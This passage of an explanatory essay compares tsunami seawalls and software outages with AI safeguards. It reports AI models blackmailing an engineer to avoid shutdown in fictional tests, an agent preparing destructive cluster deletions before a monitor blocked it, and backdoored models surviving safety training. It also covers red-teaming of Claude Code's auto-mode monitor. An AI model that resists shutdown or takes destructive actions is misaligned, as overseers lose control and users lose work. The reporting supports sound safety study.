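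Moving houses uphill makes the walls harder to justify, because a kilometre of wall may then protect only a few dozen workplaces. Fifty workplaces worth 50 million yen each would total 2.5 billion yen, less than the wall cost. The wall would also protect roads, farmland and harbours, and give workers time to escape, but a town that had moved all its houses could reasonably have chosen a lower wall.

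After five visits to Tōhoku between 2011 and 2017, Matanle and colleagues questioned whether Tarō needed its rebuilt defences when its population was shrinking and its homes were moving to higher ground. Some residents dislike losing their view of the sea. Fujita, a 52-year-old who lives behind a 12.5-metre wall that replaced a 4-metre breakwater, told the Taipei Times, "It feels like we are in jail". Fishing and tourist towns have practical reasons to want a view of the water, which also helps people see a tsunami coming.

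A shrinking population also leaves fewer taxpayers to fund seawall maintenance. In March 2026, the South China Morning Post's *15 years after Fukushima disaster, Japan struggles with rising maintenance costs* put the cost of maintaining seawalls and public housing for disaster victims in the three worst-hit prefectures at more than $923.7 million.

### Ōfunato redraws its evacuation zone

Japan's weather agency issues an advisory for a tsunami of up to 1 metre, a warning for one of up to 3 metres, and a major warning for anything higher. Until May 2026 the city of Ōfunato, in Iwate, responded to all three by ordering everyone, more than 6,000 residents, out of the zone that the largest possible tsunami would flood.

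Since 1 June, advisories and warnings have mostly covered only the land on the seaward side of the walls. An advisory now applies to no residents, only to people such as anglers and fish farmers, and a warning applies to about 110 residents. *視点／津波注意報・警報に伴う避難指示対象区域見直し㊤* (佐藤, 2026), an article in the local newspaper Tōkai Shimpō, reports the city's reasons, which were that national guidelines had changed and that the seawalls and self-closing gates were finished and working. The mayor, Kiyoshi Fuchigami, said that the old orders disrupted daily life too much, but that people must not become less alert to tsunamis.

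Ōfunato's official policy is now for people to stay put when the nearest seawall is higher than the forecast wave. The city has good reasons for this, since an advisory could last overnight, and sending 6,000 people uphill for a half-metre wave that a high seawall will stop teaches them that orders are false alarms. But the policy also takes away the practice that small events used to provide, and Troncoso Parady and colleagues found that people were slower to leave when the nearest wall was higher than the forecast wave.

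Much depends on whether the first forecast is right. In 2011 the first forecast for Iwate was 3 metres, which would count as an ordinary warning today. After an earthquake too big to measure quickly, the weather agency now issues a major warning with the word "huge" instead of a height. City officials still tell people to head uphill, or get ready to, after strong or long shaking, without waiting for an order. That advice doesn't help with an earthquake like the one in 1896, which shook too gently to alarm anyone.

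The city also plans to use the walls to attract companies to land that the largest tsunami would flood. At a council meeting in June 2026, the mayor said that the city would tell companies about the smaller evacuation zone and the state of the walls. 高橋 (2026), in *避難指示区域見直しで論戦 市議会 ２議員が一般質問 当局「適時適切な啓発続ける」*, reports that one councillor welcomed this and another feared the loss of awareness built up since 2011. The city government is itself encouraging the levee effect that Tobin described.

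The new exposure would be less deadly than the old because workers are awake, usually leave at night and can practise evacuating, whereas the 1933 tsunami caught families in bed. By March 2026, Japanese law required 184 businesses in Ōfunato's flood zone to have evacuation plans. One shopping centre there, with about 30 shops, has decided to close and evacuate at every tsunami warning, although the city no longer orders it to. Deaths in a level 2 tsunami should therefore be lower than in 2011, but property losses could gradually rise again.

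### What happened when the warnings came

The nearest thing to a real test came in the early evening of Monday 20 April 2026, when a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku triggered a tsunami warning for the Iwate coast. In Ōfunato the authorities closed roads near the shore, and long queues of cars formed as people tried to get home. Bus staff led high-school pupils to a shelter, according to 東海新報's *視点／津波注意報・警報に伴う避難指示区域見直し㊦* (2026). Nobody seems to have published the share of residents who evacuated, so we cannot tell whether people behind the new walls responded better than people did in 2011.

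The neighbouring city of Rikuzentakata surveyed its residents about a different alert that followed the same earthquake. After a large earthquake in this region, the government may advise people to stay ready for a week in case a bigger one follows, as one did in March 2011. The city sent questionnaires to 1,000 adults and about 470 replied. While the advice was in force, 34% of respondents checked their emergency supplies, 25% stayed ready to flee at once and 31% did nothing in particular. People who return a questionnaire about disasters are probably more careful than those who don't, so the true share who did nothing may be higher.

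Yoshio Nakamura, the head of the city's disaster office, worries about the habits people may form after living through several of these alerts without harm. He says they may get used to checking their preparations or to doing nothing (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*).

On 1 November 2026, 4,115 people, more than the year before, took part in the tsunami drill in Rikuzentakata, a city of about 18,000. The city also called all 293 of its staff through an automated telephone system and confirmed the safety and availability of about 90% of them within ten minutes (東海新報, *命守る行動と準備を実践 市内で津波避難等訓練 昨年上回る4115人参加*, 2026). The drill imagined a magnitude 9 earthquake at 11 a.m. on a Sunday, with working telephones and no commuters on the roads.

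## When a digital defence fails everywhere at once

When one of Tarō's seawalls collapsed in 2011, it did not weaken the wall in the next bay. Security software lacks this separation because millions of computers run identical copies of a program, and the company that makes it can change them all within minutes. This lets the company respond quickly to new attacks, but its mistakes can reach every customer just as fast.

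Two companies have published detailed accounts of such mistakes. In both cases the defence itself caused the damage when no attack was under way, whereas a levee can breach only when there is water against it.

### Seventy-eight minutes

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program that starts and block malicious ones. An error in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

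CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. After long testing, each new version went to the company's own staff, then to customers who wanted it early, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out small files of rules for spotting new attack methods. These files did not go through the same stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived.

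CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule that the company added in February 2024. Each rule of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. For almost five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The tool that checked new rules wrongly assumed that Falcon supplied 21 values. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a real condition in the last field. Falcon looked for the 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

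CrowdStrike says it trusted the new rules partly because four earlier rules of the same type had caused no trouble in March and April. But none of those four used the 21st field, so they could not have revealed the fault, and their record was as poor a guide to the risk as the example town's thirty quiet years behind its wall.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed more than eight million computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. A computer that crashes while starting up cannot download a repair, so technicians had to fix many by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), many computers were back online within hours. About 99% of the usual number were running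 by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

Falcon contains machine-learning models, but they had no part in the crash. The faulty file held pattern-matching rules that engineers had written. The models reach customers only with full versions of the program, so they went through the staged release that the rule files skipped.

### An oversized file

Cloudflare, another American company, runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model bases its estimate on about 60 traits of the request, called features. Cloudflare sends an updated file of these features to every machine on its network every few minutes because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

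On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the query behind the file then picked up a second set of tables and returned duplicate features. The file doubled in size. The software that loads it had a limit of 200 features and stopped with an error when the file exceeded that. (Twice 60 is only 120, and the post-mortem does not explain the difference.)

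From about 11:20 UTC, visitors to many sites saw error pages. The failure came and went at first because the permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too. They restored an old copy of the file at 14:30, and everything was normal again by 17:06. Cloudflare (2025) later said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, although its own timeline suggests about three hours.

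Sites still using an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but every request to them received a score of zero, so sites that blocked likely bots turned real visitors away. Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots also failed, and because the company uses that test on its own login page, most customers could not log in to change their settings. Cloudflare's security controls also delayed the repair by keeping its engineers out of tools they needed.

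The error pages in this outage came from ordinary code that could not handle a long file, not from a bad prediction by the machine learning model. A hand-written blocklist could have failed in the same way. The model contributed indirectly because it needed fresh data, which is why Cloudflare sent a new file to every machine so often, without trying it on a few machines first.

Neither company's post-mortem estimates the cost of its outage. If repairing each of the eight million computers in the CrowdStrike outage took a technician half an hour at $40 an hour, the labour would have cost $160 million. That excludes the cost of everything the owners could not do while the computers were down, which was probably larger.

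### Slower updates

Cloudflare had another outage seventeen days later, while it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. The main change went out in stages, but it did not work with an internal testing tool. Although switching off the tool was not urgent, engineers did so through a system that changes every machine within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic lost service for about 25 minutes. The outage did not involve machine learning.

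Both companies responded by releasing such changes in stages. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, waiting before each step. It also lets customers choose when and where the rules arrive. Cloudflare already released its software this way, with automatic reversal if errors rose. In May 2026 it announced that it had extended the method to most settings changes.

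Releasing updates in stages limits crashes but delays protection. Suppose one rule file in 10,000 is bad enough to crash every computer that receives it. If CrowdStrike sends each file to eight million computers at once, it crashes an average of 800 per file. If it sends each file to 1% of them and waits two hours before sending it to the rest, it crashes an average of 8. But the other 99% then go two extra hours without the new rule. If the attack that the rule blocks does as much damage to a computer as a crash, the delay is worthwhile as long as the attack would hit fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the waiting computers in those two hours. If an attack does ten times as much damage as a crash, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

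A fast-spreading worm could exceed either limit. The file CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 was a much easier case. It was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods, so a short delay would have done little harm. The crashes also began soon after the file arrived, so the fault would have shown up in the first group.

Staging works only if somebody notices the damage in time. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a failure in Cloudflare's safety programme. The company was automating the removal of customers' internet addresses from its network, a risky manual task. A query that should have listed only the addresses awaiting removal returned all of them, and the software started deleting them one after another. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks. At that rate it would have withdrawn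 the rest in about two and a half hours. Tuber and Trumic put the incident at six hours and seven minutes, though their timeline of the disruption covers an hour less.

The companies also changed what happens when a bad file gets through. Falcon now checks the length of the list before reading from it. Cloudflare's bot filter keeps using its last good file, and if there is none, it lets traffic through without a score, which engineers call failing open. This keeps websites running, but anyone who can trigger the fault on purpose can then get past the filter. Customers who route their traffic around Cloudflare during an outage also give up its protection. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had done this, including whether they had a plan to undo their temporary workarounds.

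Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, had a comparable failure in August 2026. After a bad update, scans on some computers crashed within seconds of starting, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix*. SC Media reports that Microsoft corrected the fault with another update. The computers mostly kept working, so owners who did not run a scan had little reason to notice. CyberInsider reports that Defender's real-time file checks may have stayed on, which would have limited the danger. None of these reports gives the number of affected computers, confirms the cause or attributes the failure to machine learning.

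### Layers that miss the same attacks

An attack that gets past several layers of digital defence for the same reason is a common-cause failure, like the loss of Fukushima's generators. A shared weakness makes the layers more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each layer's misses are attacks that the other two also miss, perhaps because all three products rely on the same list of known malware, then about 0.1% of all attacks, or one in a thousand, get through.

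Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model:

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

P is the chance that an attack gets past every layer, p is the share of attacks that each layer misses, β is the fraction of those misses that all the layers have in common, and n is the number of layers. Out of a million attacks, with p at 1%, the number that get through is:

| Layers | No shared misses | A tenth of misses shared |
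|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When layers miss the same attacks, the third and fourth add almost nothing, and two independent layers do better than four overlapping ones. A weak layer that misses different attacks can be more useful than a strong one that misses the same attacks. If the third layer missed 10% of attacks, independently of the first two, only about 108 attacks in a million would get through.

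The formula also treats attacks as random, like floods, but attackers look for weak points and tell each other when they find one. If 2% of attacks eventually used the shared gap, 20,000 in a million would get through all the layers, twice as many as any single layer missed in testing.

The same thing can happen across many copies of one defence. Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease, and by analogy, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) describes a less obvious drawback. In its mathematical model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate evaluator. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name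 on the same list, without an independent ranking. The two firms can then make worse hires overall than if both had used their own evaluators, although each firm does better by choosing the algorithm.

This result depends on the firms competing for the same applicants. Two companies that filter malware do not compete in this way, so a more accurate shared filter should help both of them in an ordinary year. Their danger, like the farmers', is a single fault that hits everyone at once.

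### Whether AI safety techniques fail together

AI developers increasingly combine several safety measures so that if one fails, the others still work, a strategy known as defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask to what extent such measures would fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail independently one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If they always fail together, the combination fails one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

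Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for aligning AI systems, or getting them to behave as people intend. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly. In a variant, another AI model rates the answers by following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

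They compared each technique with seven conditions that might defeat it, and five of the conditions threaten all three of these techniques:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
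- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

Dung and Mai list only these five weaknesses for human feedback, so neither of the other two techniques makes up for any of them. They attribute much of the overlap to all three techniques fitting the standard way of building AI models.

Other pairs of defences share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven failure conditions, poor generalisation, threatens both. But they know of no highly capable system trained with debate, so this combination is still untried in such systems.

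These assessments are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques that are weak in the same condition might still fail on different occasions, so the comparison gives no value for β. The analysis is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and then trains those systems on the results. Dung and Mai mark this technique as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out the monitoring of models in use, which is the safeguard most like Falcon or a bot filter.

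Some experimental evidence suggests that defences can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour with three standard methods, including human feedback and training on deliberately difficult examples. The behaviour could survive all three. A planted fault may be harder to remove than an accidental one, but the experiment shows that adding methods need not add much protection.

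### What shared defences are worth

An advantage of large shared defences is that their failures are rare and often short. Cloudflare's November outage, its worst since 2019, lasted three hours, which over six years averages half an hour a year for each site. A small company running its own filter might well lose more time than that to its own mistakes, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

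Shared defences can also use data from some customers to protect others. Cloudflare trains its models on traffic from across its whole network, and CrowdStrike uses data from its customers' computers to improve Falcon. If a new attack reaches a thousand companies one after another, detecting it once may be enough for a shared defence to protect the rest, whereas companies with separate defences would each have to identify it themselves. This benefit depends on fast updates, which also made the outages so widespread.

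Recovery from a digital failure is usually much faster than recovery from a flood. It took 43 days to drain New Orleans, while Cloudflare's two outages in 2025 lasted hours or less. Full recovery from the Falcon failure took days because the damage was spread over millions of separate computers, whereas Cloudflare could repair its network centrally.

The companies have not published enough data for anyone to weigh the attacks stopped against the outages. Cloudflare says it serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, but a challenge is a test that a visitor takes to get into a site, so the figure is a poor guide to how many attacks it stops. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks that would have succeeded without the defence, which is lower than the number blocked because some of those would have failed anyway. It would also need the typical cost of a successful attack, how often outages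 of each size happen, and how much customers lose in each one, including from attacks on those who switched their protection off.

As an invented example, suppose a defence on eight million computers cuts each one's yearly chance of a serious infection from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents 40,000 infections a year. Suppose also that a faulty update crashes all of them once every 20 years, an average of 400,000 crashes a year. The defence is then worth having only if an infection costs more than ten times as much as a crash. A ransomware attack that locks a company's files could easily cost that much, but a program that only shows unwanted adverts would not.

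The more realistic choice is between one large supplier and several smaller ones. If ten equally careful suppliers shared the eight million machines, the average number of crashes would stay the same, but the worst outage would crash 800,000 computers. Each supplier would also see only a tenth of the attacks. If that raised the yearly chance of infection from 0.5% to 0.6%, 8,000 more computers would be infected each year.

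Whether it is better to have more suppliers, and so more frequent but smaller outages, depends a lot on who does the repairs. If technicians could move freely between companies, an outage a tenth of the size would be over in about a tenth of the time. Ten small outages together would then cause about a tenth as much lost computer time as one large one. But if each company's own staff repair its computers, a company that is hit is down for just as long whether the outage is large or small, and having more suppliers reduces the lost time much less. A company could protect itself better by using two suppliers on different groups of its computers, though it would have to pay for both and train its staff on both.

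## Whether safer everyday AI makes its rare failures worse

The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare happened because a defence broke, whereas the levee effect concerns a defence that works. An AI defence would have to meet three conditions to have the same effect. It would need a design level, meaning that it stops the harms its makers trained and tested it on but does much worse on others. People would have to hand over more tasks and access because everyday errors had become rare, as they build on the land behind a levee. They would also have to get worse at coping without the defence. There is some evidence for each condition, but it comes from different systems, and nobody seems to have studied all three in one system.

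### Passing the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. Some models chose to do serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train its own models not to behave this way.

Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined the harmful option, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this material, to about 1%.

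The same training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which look for a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

So this training had something like a levee's design level. On this evidence, it does not seem to have made the model worse beyond that level, and the worst case stayed about the same. But it left developers less able to see problems, and Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

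A safeguard can also cover harms that its makers never listed. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

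These experiments used small and mid-sized models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

### Handing over more of the work

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask permission before each riskier command. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often.

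In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

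Exposure is clearly growing, but it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from the system's good record, because the program was also becoming more useful and its users were learning to set it larger tasks. The causes of growth are also hard to separate in New Orleans East.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most permission requests with auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. To compare it with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

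The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 11%. Auto mode would therefore have to face almost eight times as many dangerous commands as a person before it let more of them through. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more finished code changes, a much smaller increase. But the testers were probably more careless than people usually are, because they had no work of their own to lose.

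Keeping a person as a second check would have helped less than the testers' usual refusal rate suggests. The testers had refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. At their usual rate they would have refused about sixteen. People and software tended to miss the same commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

The most important question for the levee effect is whether the worst harms became more common. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting records from a company's live database. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity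 level tested.

That is evidence against a levee effect, although it is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if no one were safer. Two months of data also can't reveal a loss that comes once in twenty years. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

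### Doctors without their assistant

Four decades ago the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that reliable automation leaves people with rare, difficult emergencies and little practice at handling them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this observation to AI systems that write and defend software. The best-known measurements of the effect come from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the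 researchers could compare the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

Unaided detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. The 13 doctors in their study performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

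| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it was introduced, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If lost skill were the only cause, the loss would have to be larger than the help from AI. More likely, something else changed as well. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the workload could have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors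 with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those centres' rates had been high by chance in the earlier three months.

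The Polish doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination, about the same as the 0.062 they found before. So the study shows no sign that the worst misses became more common, though with so few cases the true rate could have risen or fallen by half.

The Norwegian result is decent evidence against a lasting loss of skill. The Polish study estimated that exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%, while the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors excludes a fall of more than 24%. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. But the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors either. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it couldn't have made them complacent.

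Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the lapse is a habit that fades, it will be worst on the first day without the system, which is also when people must cope alone if a defence fails without warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. There is even less evidence on whether organisations drop their other precautions. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *The AI Safety Paradox* claims that software developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code then leave out their own security controls. This is plausible, but the essay contains no data.

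### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a much bolder argument about AI far more powerful than a programming assistant. They argue that if such AI threatens humanity, safety measures make the danger worse.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so if you hand it over she may die instead of breaking a few bones. The argument about AI has four premises:

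1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that we should not provide the safety measures as a puzzle, because the argument for it seems sound but few people will accept it. They ask readers which premise they would give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

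This is more like the forest fires that Kates and colleagues described than like a levee, because the hazard itself grows for as long as nothing goes wrong. With a levee, the town grows but the river stays the same.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires ever more precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. AI could help to build the safeguards, but if its capacities for protection and harm were evenly matched, the balance would fluctuate, and one brief shift towards harm would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

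People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, which challenges the second premise. Critics reply that rescue measures have the same weak points, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the time, so that a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average year is still 10, but the average damage rises to 125. Critics do concede that a higher climb might be safer overall if handles fixed to the rock helped the climber up and also let her catch herself as she fell.

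The third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging everything by the first failure. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but it is still obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, unlike the attacks on the town and the city, a final AI catastrophe is not certain, since a superintelligent system might ignore us. An early disaster might also make a later one less likely, and AI that seems safe might attract money that makes the catastrophe come sooner.

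Other holists argue that the benefits of AI outweigh a catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that those benefits are too speculative to bet on. Others argue that a more serious first failure would teach us more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one failure worse, it makes each later one worse too. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would permanently stop people from building such systems.

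### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues relax most of their premises into statements about what we should expect, but they still treat eventual failure as certain. Much of their argument depends on that premise. If the yearly chance of failure stays at 1%, like that of the 100-year flood, failure is 99% likely within five centuries. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that failure ever happens is only about 2%.

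Their point about fallible people and devices is a reason to think the yearly chance of failure can't keep halving, but it doesn't make failure certain on any timescale that matters. If the yearly chance stopped falling at 1 in 10,000, the cumulative chance of failure would take about 7,000 years to reach 50%.

If safety measures might prevent failure, the argument becomes the same break-even calculation as for a wall. Suppose AI is sure to fail without the measures but has a one in four chance of failing with them. The measures then do net harm only if the later failure is more than four times as bad as the one that would have happened without them. In the original argument, failure is certain even with the measures, so they cannot prevent it and do net harm if they make it even slightly worse.

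There may also be a limit to how much the damage could grow. If the early failure would kill a billion people, a later one could kill at most about eight times as many at today's population. Cutting the chance of the later failure to less than one in eight would then save lives on average. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there is a maximum, since an AI could do worse things to people than kill them.

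The third premise is an empirical claim offered without measurements. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, which gives the premise a little support. But running a model unattended for longer is very different from making it more powerful, and companies would probably build more capable models with or without that safeguard. The premise is therefore a guess, as it is in other versions of the perversity thesis.

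### Small failures as warnings

A more modest argument is that small failures keep people alert, so a safeguard that prevents them removes a useful warning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed the built-in checks, and in others it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault.

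Participants caught 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault.

If that pattern is real, the effect of a warning fades after one good result, much faster than flood memory does in Di Baldassarre's model. The comparison is weak because the group with a task in between had only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. People also did better in the second half of the study (51% caught, up from 28%), after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a plain report of past errors might do more good than experiencing a failure.

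A failure can serve as a warning without hurting anyone. The blackmail that led Anthropic to change its training took place in fictional tests. Anthropic also gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to look for harmful actions that auto mode would let through. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's check, and Apollo tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

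Blocked actions also leave a record. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent tried to shut down programs across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, so engineers could study a serious failure that had been prevented.

A company chose to publish these cases about its own product. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Corps built the canal walls despite a clear warning from its 1985 load test. Developers can also make a test useless as a warning by accident, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on cases like the test. They treat a test as useful only while it stays separate from the training, which is probably the most practical lesson here for anyone who wants to keep learning from small failures.

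### Attackers, repairs and the rarest harms

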